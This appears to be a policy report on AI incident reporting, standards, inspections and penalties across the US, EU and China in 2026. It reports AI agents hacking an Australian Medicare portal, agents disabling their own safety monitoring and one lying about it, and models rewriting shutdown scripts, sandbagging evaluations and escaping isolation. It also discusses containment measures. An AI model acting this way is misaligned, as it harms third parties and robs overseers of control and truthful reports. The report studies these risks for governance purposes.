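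Companies should prepare response teams and hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, suspend or retrain a model if necessary, and notify regulators of significant incidents. According to the newsletter, the document mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and leaves out loss of control. In most of the document's examples, the AI service is attacked or produces bad text, so a company whose own agent attacked somebody else would find little guidance on how to grade the incident. Still, a company that had practised shutting down a model after a data leak would be better prepared to shut down an agent.

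### How the Medicare breach came to light

Information Age reconstructed the Medicare case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November 2026. OpenAI staff had asked an agent without the usual public safeguards to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

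The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the agent had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

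OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team learned of it. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. Its analysts confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). His complaint is fair, but the nine days it took for the news to reach his office also matter if the aim is a fast response.

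### The breach under each law

The table gives the date a report would have been due if the breach had counted. For the developer's duties, it assumes that OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Would the breach count? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August |
| New York, RAISE Act, had it been in force | Almost certainly not | 15 August |
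| EU AI Act alone | Doubtful | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| China's measures, had the portal been Chinese | Probably not, because the damage was too small | Within two hours of the agency's discovery in September |

The breach fits none of the categories in California's law. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model's weights were not affected. The category for deception covers only deception of the developer, and there is no sign that the agent, which attacked a third party, deceived OpenAI.

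Even a report to California might not have helped Australia. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The reporting provisions don't require anyone to tell the victim, and they don't mention foreign governments. New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government, but it doesn't have to.

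An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have come closer to covering the case. It counted a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that broke into a server when it was supposed to research spending fits the first condition well, but OpenAI could still have argued that access to a statistics portal was poor evidence of such a risk.

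The EU's AI Act would have required a report only if the agent had caused one of the harms it lists, but the portal kept running and no personal data is known to have been lost. A supervisor would have had a stronger case under the code, which names cyberattacks and which OpenAI has signed. But OpenAI could have objected that the agent was internal and the victim was in Australia.

China's two-hour deadline for central government bodies would have produced the latest report, because it applies to the operator of the hacked network, and Services Australia didn't know about the breach until OpenAI told it. A developer has logs of what its agent did, so it may be able to detect an attack that the victim missed.

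No rule in the table would have required a report in June or July. Every fixed deadline starts when somebody learns of the incident, and OpenAI may have needed up to 54 days to find this one. A company that never checks its logs could avoid these deadlines. The EU code comes closest to preventing this. Its signatories promise to track relevant information continuously because early signs of an incident are easily lost or overwritten, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

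### What OpenAI disclosed

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The Straits Times reported that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the forensic work. Safeguards that make it harder to attack a network may therefore also make it harder to investigate an attack.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's practice does little to clarify the threshold. By early September, it had filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that the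 company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes disclose more than the law clearly requires. However, OpenAI chose which cases to include and published most of them months after they happened. The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

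The number 19 is little help in comparing OpenAI with its competitors, because a company that searches billions of runs will find more incidents than one that searches none. If customers and journalists treat a long list as proof of a dangerous product, other companies have a reason to search less.

A few days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases are closer than the Medicare breach to the deception that California and New York list. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence. If so, the company could conclude that catastrophic risk had not materially increased and that it did not have to report the cases. Because companies make this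 judgement first, officials may never learn of an incident that a company decides not to report.

### The costs of wider reporting

Broader definitions would bring in more reports than supervisors could read. If a developer reviewed a billion agent runs and one in a million contained an unauthorised action, it would have 1,000 incidents to report. Most would be trivial, and an emergency office could easily miss a serious one. This is a good reason to separate urgent reports from the rest. Developers could report a successful break-in individually and send a quarterly summary of failed attempts. The EU code already lets them combine similar incidents.

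Companies also worry about reporting the same event several times. Both American laws let the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal scheme, if one is created. In sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as finance and medical devices, the EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems limits the AI Act's reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. A common form would also help. California's and New York's forms require the same four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

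Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A report can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit over the Hugging Face case. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The Chinese measures go further and let authorities reduce or waive penalties for an operator that had reasonable protections and reported on time.

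Without an incentive to report, a company's lawyers may advise silence, and an unreported incident is unlikely to be discovered. California can fine a company for failing to report, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely partly on whistleblowers.

A detailed report could also help an attacker if it leaked, since it might explain how a model escaped. Confidentiality reduces that danger but also keeps the information from other developers. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, and New York's follows in 2028. Annual summaries are too slow for flaws that other companies could fix within days. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests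 that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help American officials, but not a foreign agency in the position of Services Australia. The shared alerts promised in the Paris Call could also reach agencies abroad, if the signatories deliver them.

Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA does not regulate airlines, and its staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

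A testing institute such as Britain's could collect AI incident reports as NASA does for aviation, because it cannot fine anyone. Anonymity would work less well than it does for the thousands of pilots who fly the same type of aircraft. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful account of a model's escape would often identify the company. Protection from penalties would therefore matter more than removing names, but it would have to exclude cases of serious harm or deliberate concealment.

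The aviation scheme also accepts reports from individuals, which may be the feature most worth copying. Under a similar scheme for AI, an engineer who saw an agent probe a hospital's network could report it even if the company's lawyers had decided the event fell outside the legal definition of an incident.

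## Technical standards and safety frameworks

Legislators can require an AI service to be safe without explaining how to check, so technical experts write standards that set out a method, a measurement or a pass mark. A supervisor can punish a company for breaking a law, but not merely for ignoring a voluntary standard. In China, the prefix "GB" marks a mandatory national standard, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, while "GB/T" marks a recommended one, such as GB/T 45654, which sets out the test used in the filing of chatbots.

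### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is to cite it in a rule. If a health ministry told hospitals to buy only AI agents tested under a certain standard, that standard would become compulsory for anyone selling agents to hospitals. California's SB 53 refers to standards in a weaker way. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but largely lets them choose which ones.

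European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request, and supervisors presume that a company following one meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets those requirements, which few small firms would choose to do.

Chinese officials often make a standard binding by measuring companies against it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects this to happen with TC260's newest safety framework. In a television interview that 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen called the framework a "ruler" that regulators can hold against a company, although it is not mandatory. Wen doesn't speak for the CAC, but the CAC's offices already use GB/T 45654 this way when they decide on filings.

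| Document | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, with the CAC's guidance | Guidance only |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260, with companies | Voluntary on paper, in practice a condition of filing |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Voluntary; signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance |
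| Developers' safety frameworks | Each developer | Enforceable against large developers in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| International guideline on generative AI risks | China and other countries | None yet |

### China's framework from 2024 to 2025

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. It lists loss of control last, as a future possibility under "ethical risks". Its technical measures against ethical risks are screening training data and outputs for discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Only the emergency controls might help with an AI that copied itself to other computers.

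The framework also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached a certain threshold, but it gave no figure. China's filing rules still depend on whether the public can use a service, not on how capable it is.

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, added a class of indirect or "derivative" risks, such as effects on employment. It also introduced the first principles for grading risks by severity, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European standards expert's office in China. China Daily reported that an annex on trustworthy AI called for ultimate human control and for aligning AI with human values. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats this version as a roadmap for future standards and describes growing concern about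 the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared the framework's first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second version has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including a way to return to an earlier version of a model during development. The comparison slightly overstates how much guidance the second version gives. A developer can learn from such a list that it needs a way to shut its model down, but not how fast the shutdown must work or how to test it.

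### What Framework 3.0 contains

TC260 published the third version on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, the drafters included research institutes, companies and the CAC's data and technology centre. This version is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

TC260 keeps three classes of risk:

- Inherent risks come from the model, its algorithms, its training data, or the chips and software it runs on.
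- Application risks come from how people use AI. They now include separate entries for AI agents, for robots and other "embodied" AI, and for the effect of AI on cybersecurity.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The most important change is that the document lists deception among the inherent risks, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. According to the document, a model trying to complete a task may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. Loss of control was treated as a remote ethical problem in 2024, but two years later the document describes some of the behaviour that could lead to it as an existing weakness of models.

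A box in the text gives three examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others, trying to improve their test scores, broke out of isolation and attacked real systems outside. The drafters conclude that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt a model, and whether safety tests are valid. Their conclusion is significant because the same committee writes the tests for China's filing procedure.

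The preface warns about self-improvement without proposing a limit. The drafters do call for research into common international guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests they do not think adequate ones exist.

The proposal would grade risks by three factors: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A medical agent in a thousand hospitals would rank high on at least two. A powerful model that only a developer's 200 engineers can use would rank high on intelligence but low on scale. Averaging the factors could give it a moderate grade, even though it could cause serious harm if it escaped even once. Using the highest of the three ratings as the grade would avoid this.

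The framework for managing agent risks takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version. The main text divides these risks into four kinds. In a hospital's booking agent, a permission risk is that the agent could have a doctor's password and open records it doesn't need. A planning risk is that a hidden instruction on a website could change its goal. A tool use risk is that a corrupted drug database could send it false answers, and a memory risk is that it could remember one patient's details and reveal them to another. Engineers can test for each of these failures, so the agent material is a better basis for standards than the general language on human control.

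The drafters also propose regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let a company try out a new product under supervision with some room for mistakes. These differ from the isolated computing environments that engineers also call sandboxes, which a company in a regulatory sandbox may still need. China's existing schemes are local. 中金在线's commentary *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026) criticizes them because admission in one place is not valid nationwide, so a company admitted in Chengdu may have to start again elsewhere. A national standard for entry and testing would help if cities agreed to accept one another's results.

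### From framework to national standard

TC260 turns its frameworks into standards in stages. In January 2025 it published a plan for standards to implement the first framework. For some topics it first issues a practice guide, a short technical document with quick advice, and then a draft standard for comment. A director of a cybersecurity industry alliance told CCTV News that industry associations could also bring users and security firms together to write group standards, which may later become industry or national standards.

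TC260's work on grading AI applications shows how the standard-setting process works. The committee set out principles in its September 2025 framework and published a practice guide in January 2026. In April it named classification and grading a priority for the year. It has since published a draft standard, which China Briefing describes as covering physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harms as well as cybersecurity. This progress is reasonably fast, but inspectors still can't rely on a draft to decide which grade to accept.

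In March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. The vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. This should help the ministries coordinate, since the police and the industry ministry's researchers will debate the same draft instead of writing separate ones.

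TC260 also published a 90-page report on agent safety in the spring. According to AI Safety in China, it identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. The six include standards for testing agents, connecting them, coordinating several agents, and grading agent applications. A general security framework is first on the list and will probably appear first. Most of the report deals with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. It also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be relevant to loss of control.

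In November the National Development and Reform Commission promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI but gave no timetable. If TC260 follows its usual pattern, these could cover anything from training data to how a company retires a model. Its record suggests that it will address current harms first. Like their drafts, China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms rather than frontier risks, as AI Safety in China noted when the final versions appeared.

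### The European code and the missing standards

The EU created the code of practice to give developers of general-purpose models something to follow until it had harmonised standards for them. The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the work on the safety chapter, and they finished in nine months, according to their statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies, researchers and campaigners commented on successive drafts, which the experts wrote.

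Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

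The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A signatory promises to write a safety framework, identify and analyse the model's systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. It must also protect the model's weights, assign responsibility for risks inside the company, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report on each model. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological or similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

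METR (2025) provides a sample framework for companies. For each risk, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do, states the safeguards required at each tier, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. The developer runs either a light or a full evaluation at certain points in development and includes a safety margin in the results.

The code's main weakness as a standard is that developers define much of the risk scale themselves. One company might put a model in its highest cyber tier once it can attack a small office network, while another might do so only once a model can take over a bank. Both might follow the procedure correctly, but a supervisor could not compare their reports. The AI Office can object to a tier that is obviously too lax, though it would need its own view of where the threshold should be.

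A harmonised standard could settle that, but the European process is slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in late 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. The delay was one of the main reasons the EU gave for postponing its rules on high-risk systems.

### Developers' frameworks under state law

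California's SB 53 has each large AI developer write its own safety framework, so legislators did not have to wait for a standards committee. The developer must set thresholds for dangerous abilities, explain its safeguards, and follow what it has published. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer can therefore weaken its framework over time. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can remove it, publish a justification and still comply.

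Vague wording also makes safety frameworks hard to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies to find out what each company had committed to do. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, that cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. A California lawyer would need to work out a company's commitments in a similar way before going to court. It would be much harder to prove that a company failed to "consider" outside advice than that it skipped a test it had promised to run within a week of finishing training.

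### The international guideline

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator announced that it had worked with several other countries to draft an international standard, a guide to responding to the risks of generative AI systems. Xinhua calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. It is still a proposal, and international standards usually take about three years to go from proposal to publication, with national standards bodies voting on them along the way.

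The named risks, deepfakes and model poisoning, affect almost every country, so governments should find it easier to agree on them than on frontier models. The guideline could help a government that wants to supervise AI but can't afford its own standards programme. Using it would give Chinese experts influence over how such governments describe AI risks, as European and American experts already have through other standards. Companies would not have to follow it until a legislator, supervisor or customer asked them to.

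### How flexible standards are

People often call standards the flexible part of supervision because experts can revise them without a legislative vote. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV News that China's approach is to "run alongside" the technology and keep adjusting.

The evidence for this is mixed. TC260 can move quickly with informal documents. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned about security flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread rapidly in China, and by April TC260 had drafted a practice guide for installing, using and removing it. Formal standards take much longer. TC260 published its first draft of security requirements for generative AI in October 2023, but GB/T 45654, the national standard developed from it, did not take effect until November 2025. Regulation was faster in this case, since the CAC took about three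 months to turn its draft measures on generative AI into a binding rule.

The delay mattered less than it might seem from those dates, because companies were already using an interim version of the requirements for their filings. But such informal guidance can be risky for companies. If officials treat it as a condition of release, a developer may have to meet requirements that never went through the full comment and approval process.

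Who sits on the committees also affects the standards. The developers that helped draft GB/T 45654 then had to pass it. Including them makes sense because they know which tests are practical and which are easy to game, but they also have an interest in tests that their own models pass and that smaller competitors find expensive. WG9 has at least one member that works mainly on frontier risks, Concordia AI. European standards committees have a similar imbalance, because a large company can pay an engineer to attend years of meetings and a charity usually can't.

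### A standard for loss of control

No committee can yet specify a measure that reliably prevents loss of control. CAICT describes AI safety defences in general as still exploratory, and loss of control is one of the least understood parts of the field. TC260's call for ultimate human control is a sensible aim, but it does not give inspectors anything specific to check.

One possible standard is a shutdown test, which a model passes if it lets testers switch it off in at least 99% of trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro would fail, because it rewrote the shutdown script in 12% of relevant cases even with guardrails. But a model that recognised the test could meet any pass mark and still resist shutdown in ordinary use.

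Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would be safer, but companies could not sustain it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale. A company running 10,000 agents that each take an action every ten seconds would have 1,000 actions to check every second. If each check took 30 seconds, the company would need 30,000 people reviewing at any moment.

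A committee could instead write a containment standard that requires developers to keep the shutdown mechanism on a separate system that the model cannot reach, give agents passwords that expire after each task, store activity logs where the agents cannot alter them, and practise cutting off a running model within a fixed number of minutes. An inspector could check all of these in a day. These measures would have made several of the 2026 escapes easier to notice and stop, though a model good enough at hacking might still get around them.

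## Inspections, audits and penalties

Most of what a supervisor knows about a frontier developer comes from the developer's own filings, safety frameworks and incident reports. To check that these are accurate, the supervisor can send inspectors, require an audit, place a monitor inside the company or hear from its staff.

| Method | What the checker can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by officials | Whatever the law opens to them, usually for a few days | The public |
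| Third-party audit | Whatever the law or the contract provides | Usually the company |
| Embedded monitor | Daily work, including models the company hasn't released | Depends on the scheme |
| Whistleblower | What colleagues do and say, including things nobody wrote down | Nobody, though the employee may lose a job |

### Inspection by officials

Inspection powers vary widely by jurisdiction. The EU's AI Office can demand a model's weights, and South Korean officials can enter a company's premises. California's SB 53 creates no inspectors, so the attorney general would have to investigate a developer under general legal powers.

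China's police have new rules for inspecting companies, including AI developers. The Ministry of Public Security's Order No. 176 took effect on 1 October 2026 and replaced rules from 2018. According to the ministry's summary, carried by Xinhua, officers can look for problems online and then check them on site, and they can hire outside technical specialists. Only police at city level or above can organise remote tests in which they probe a company's systems for flaws or try to break in. Depending on what they find, police can press the company to correct faults, send it an advisory letter or penalise it.

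To limit the burden on companies, the ministry also says police must tell the CAC and the industry's regulator before a visit, and should try to visit jointly with them. This should spare developers separate visits from all three about the same server, and it gives the agencies a practical reason to share information.

Advance notice to the company is harder to justify. The ministry's earlier draft required police to tell a company the time and scope of any test of its content moderation, which would let the company tighten its filters beforehand. The draft required the same notice before police tried to break into a company's systems. Notice makes more sense there, because engineers might otherwise mistake the test for a real attack and shut down their servers.

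### Audits and the Illinois law

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, in which outside specialists check a company's records and practices against a stated standard. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill.

An audit can establish, for example, whether a developer ran every test it committed to in its safety framework before a release, which journalists cannot check from published documents. But if an auditor measures a company only against its own framework, the company can pass even if that framework is weak.

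Auditors may also be reluctant to criticize the companies that pay them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress then set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned them from selling most other services to the companies they audit. Nobody inspects AI auditors yet, and few people outside the leading laboratories know enough to do the work. The delay until 2028 gives Illinois some time to decide who is qualified.

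### Monitors inside the company

Anthropic has advocated independent monitors embedded inside AI companies. China has proposed nothing of the kind, The Straits Times reports.

Nuclear power already has inspections of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at each commercial plant, where they walk through the control room, read the maintenance records and can turn up at night. The commission rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. It recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies don't choose the inspectors or set their salaries.

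Embedded monitors would be most useful for models that a company uses only internally, which other checks miss. In the Medicare case, a monitor who could read the OpenAI security team's files and had a duty to pass on the team's findings could have alerted the Australian agency weeks earlier. The same monitor would probably not have noticed the breach in June, because one person can't read the logs of billions of agent runs.

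Monitors would also create a new risk, because someone who knows how several laboratories protect their weights would be a valuable target for spies. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a universal rule, since it would impose the cost on its competitors. That interest is a reason to examine the details of any scheme closely, especially who appoints the monitors and whether they can go to a supervisor without the company's permission. It is a weaker objection to the idea itself, because Anthropic would have to let the monitors in as well.

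### Whistleblower rules

Employees can reveal things that documents don't record, such as a manager's decision to ignore a bad test result. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

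These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A contractor who notices an AI agent probing a hospital's network would have to rely on California's general employment law.

The EU's whistleblower directive gives broader protection. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports to the AI Office in November 2025. In China, the State Council called in 2019 for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations in any industry. That was general guidance to regulators, so it gives an engineer at an AI company less to rely on than a statute would.

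### China's 2026 campaign

Much of China's visible enforcement takes place through campaigns lasting a few months, in which the CAC sets targets and local offices pursue them. On 30 April 2026 it announced a campaign against "disorder" in AI applications. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the first phase targets services that have not completed filing, weak security review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and poor labelling of AI-generated content.

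The CAC published its first results on 6 July in a notice carried by Xinhua. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents), more than 6 million pieces of illegal or harmful content and more than 26,000 accounts. They had also taken down more than 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes all 14,000 products as removed, but the Chinese verb, *chuzhi*, can also cover milder measures.

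The first phase of the previous year's campaign took down more than 3,500 AI products and penalised or closed over 3,700 accounts, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The number of products therefore roughly quadrupled, and the number of accounts rose sevenfold. Some of the increase probably reflects the growth of AI, so the figures don't prove that officials had become stricter.

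The 14,000 products also far outnumber the 2,200 services and applications that the CAC listed as filed or registered by the end of October. Many of the offending products were therefore probably small and had never been filed or registered. Officials can't learn much about those from the filing system, which is one reason they need inspections and public complaints.

The notice names five AI companies, all as examples of improvement:

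- Huawei added a check of filing and labels to its app store.
- Alibaba improved its matching of digital fingerprints and blocked keywords.
- Zhipu built a system to review conversations in which a user's intent changes over several turns.
- MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek added software to its data processing that looks for maliciously planted samples.

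Praising a company in public can encourage its competitors to copy it. But the notice doesn't say how officials checked these improvements, or whether any of the five had broken a rule beforehand.

Zhejiang's local office repeatedly retested models after asking companies to improve them, while Guangdong's combined automated checks with human review, site visits and summonses. If officials continue retesting after the campaign, it could partly offset the weakness of a filing that companies complete only once, before launch.

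The second phase targeted false, vulgar and violent content, impersonation, harm to children and fake online accounts. By 2 September officials had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to a second notice carried by Xinhua. Some offenders had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with bizarre plots, and others had invented scenes of disasters and rescues.

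Only one of the notice's seven groups of cases concerned AI services themselves, whose chatbot characters had produced pornographic or otherwise harmful material. Services that refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The CAC didn't give the amounts of the fines. It also partly masked the services' names, so the notice doesn't help parents decide which apps to delete, though it may warn the operators' competitors.

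### Sanctions over labels

Two days before announcing the campaign, the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. They were the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for chatting with AI characters. According to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026), local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

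Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) explains that China's labelling rules require a visible label for viewers and hidden data in the file that officials can use to trace responsibility. People in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. Digital Policy Alert records an earlier batch of labelling cases that the CAC concluded on 12 February 2026.

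Labels are easy to inspect. An official can generate a video and check it for the mark within minutes, and the company can hardly dispute the result. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so the case is also evidence that the CAC will publicly discipline a powerful developer, at least over a fault that is easy to prove.

### The police inspections of filed models

Police inspections of filed and registered models found that most operators concentrated on their models' output. The inspections also found false compliance. The most common kind was buying security equipment without using it, or announcing rules without following them, according to the police cyber bureau's statement in National Business Daily.

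The bureau responded by asking companies for proof that they had carried out their own rules. If a company can't show that it carried out a rule, that rule may count against it as evidence of poor management. This test is demanding, and useful for AI companies everywhere. For example, a developer that requires two people to approve any access to its model weights would need a log of who approved what. However, a cautious company might respond by writing fewer rules.

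The police did not publish company names, fines or the number of inspections, so outsiders can't tell whether "most operators" means most of 50 companies or most of 2,000.

### How much of this concerns catastrophic risk

Very little of China's published enforcement in 2026 concerned catastrophic risk. The closest example in the CAC's two notices is MiniMax's work against malicious software. The police came somewhat closer by advising companies to recognise the intent behind high-risk requests and check the purpose of sensitive questions, which could stop someone from getting help with a nerve agent. A police attempt to break into a developer's servers could also show whether thieves could steal its model weights. But neither the CAC nor the police reported testing whether a model could attack a power grid, help make a pathogen or resist shutdown.

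There are reasonable explanations for this focus on common harms. Deepfake fraud already hurts large numbers of people, and China has 602 million users of generative AI. Officials may also raise more serious dangers with developers in private. Still, officials who report a campaign's success in millions of deletions will tend to favour faults that are numerous and easy to find over a serious fault that would count as one case, such as a model escaping its test environment.

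China's local inspectors are an asset because they visit companies, retest products and get faults corrected, which few supervisors elsewhere have done with AI. China could realistically train them to check a developer's access logs or shutdown drills.

### Penalties under each law

| Law | Largest fine | Who imposes it | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
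| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, at the attorney general's request | None specific to AI |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A court, at the attorney general's request | None specific to AI |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Orders to stop or correct a practice |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of annual turnover | The CAC and other authorities | Suspension or closure of the business |

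The Chinese figure applies only to serious misuse of personal data, so a developer whose model was dangerous but involved no such misuse would mainly risk suspension.

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the AI Act, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order to reduce risk. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

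Whether a fine deters a company depends on its size and on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, the fine is F and the probability of detection is p. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

p × F > G

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would save $30 million by skipping a week of safety tests. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, so a chance of detection above 5% would be enough to deter it. A single $1 million fine in California would not deter it even if detection were certain. In South Korea, the company would save 1,500 times the maximum fine.

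This calculation ignores that the Commission may impose much less than the maximum, that California can count several violations in one case, and that a developer with a proven breach could lose customers and face lawsuits. But American state fines are so small relative to these companies that deterrence has to come mostly from publicity.

An order to withdraw a model is stronger than any of these fines, because a company can pay a fine and keep selling the model. Withdrawal would also cut off every hospital and software company in the EU that had built a service on the model, so the Commission will probably order it rarely. It is more likely to impose a restriction, such as limiting a dangerous feature to customers whose identity the developer has verified.

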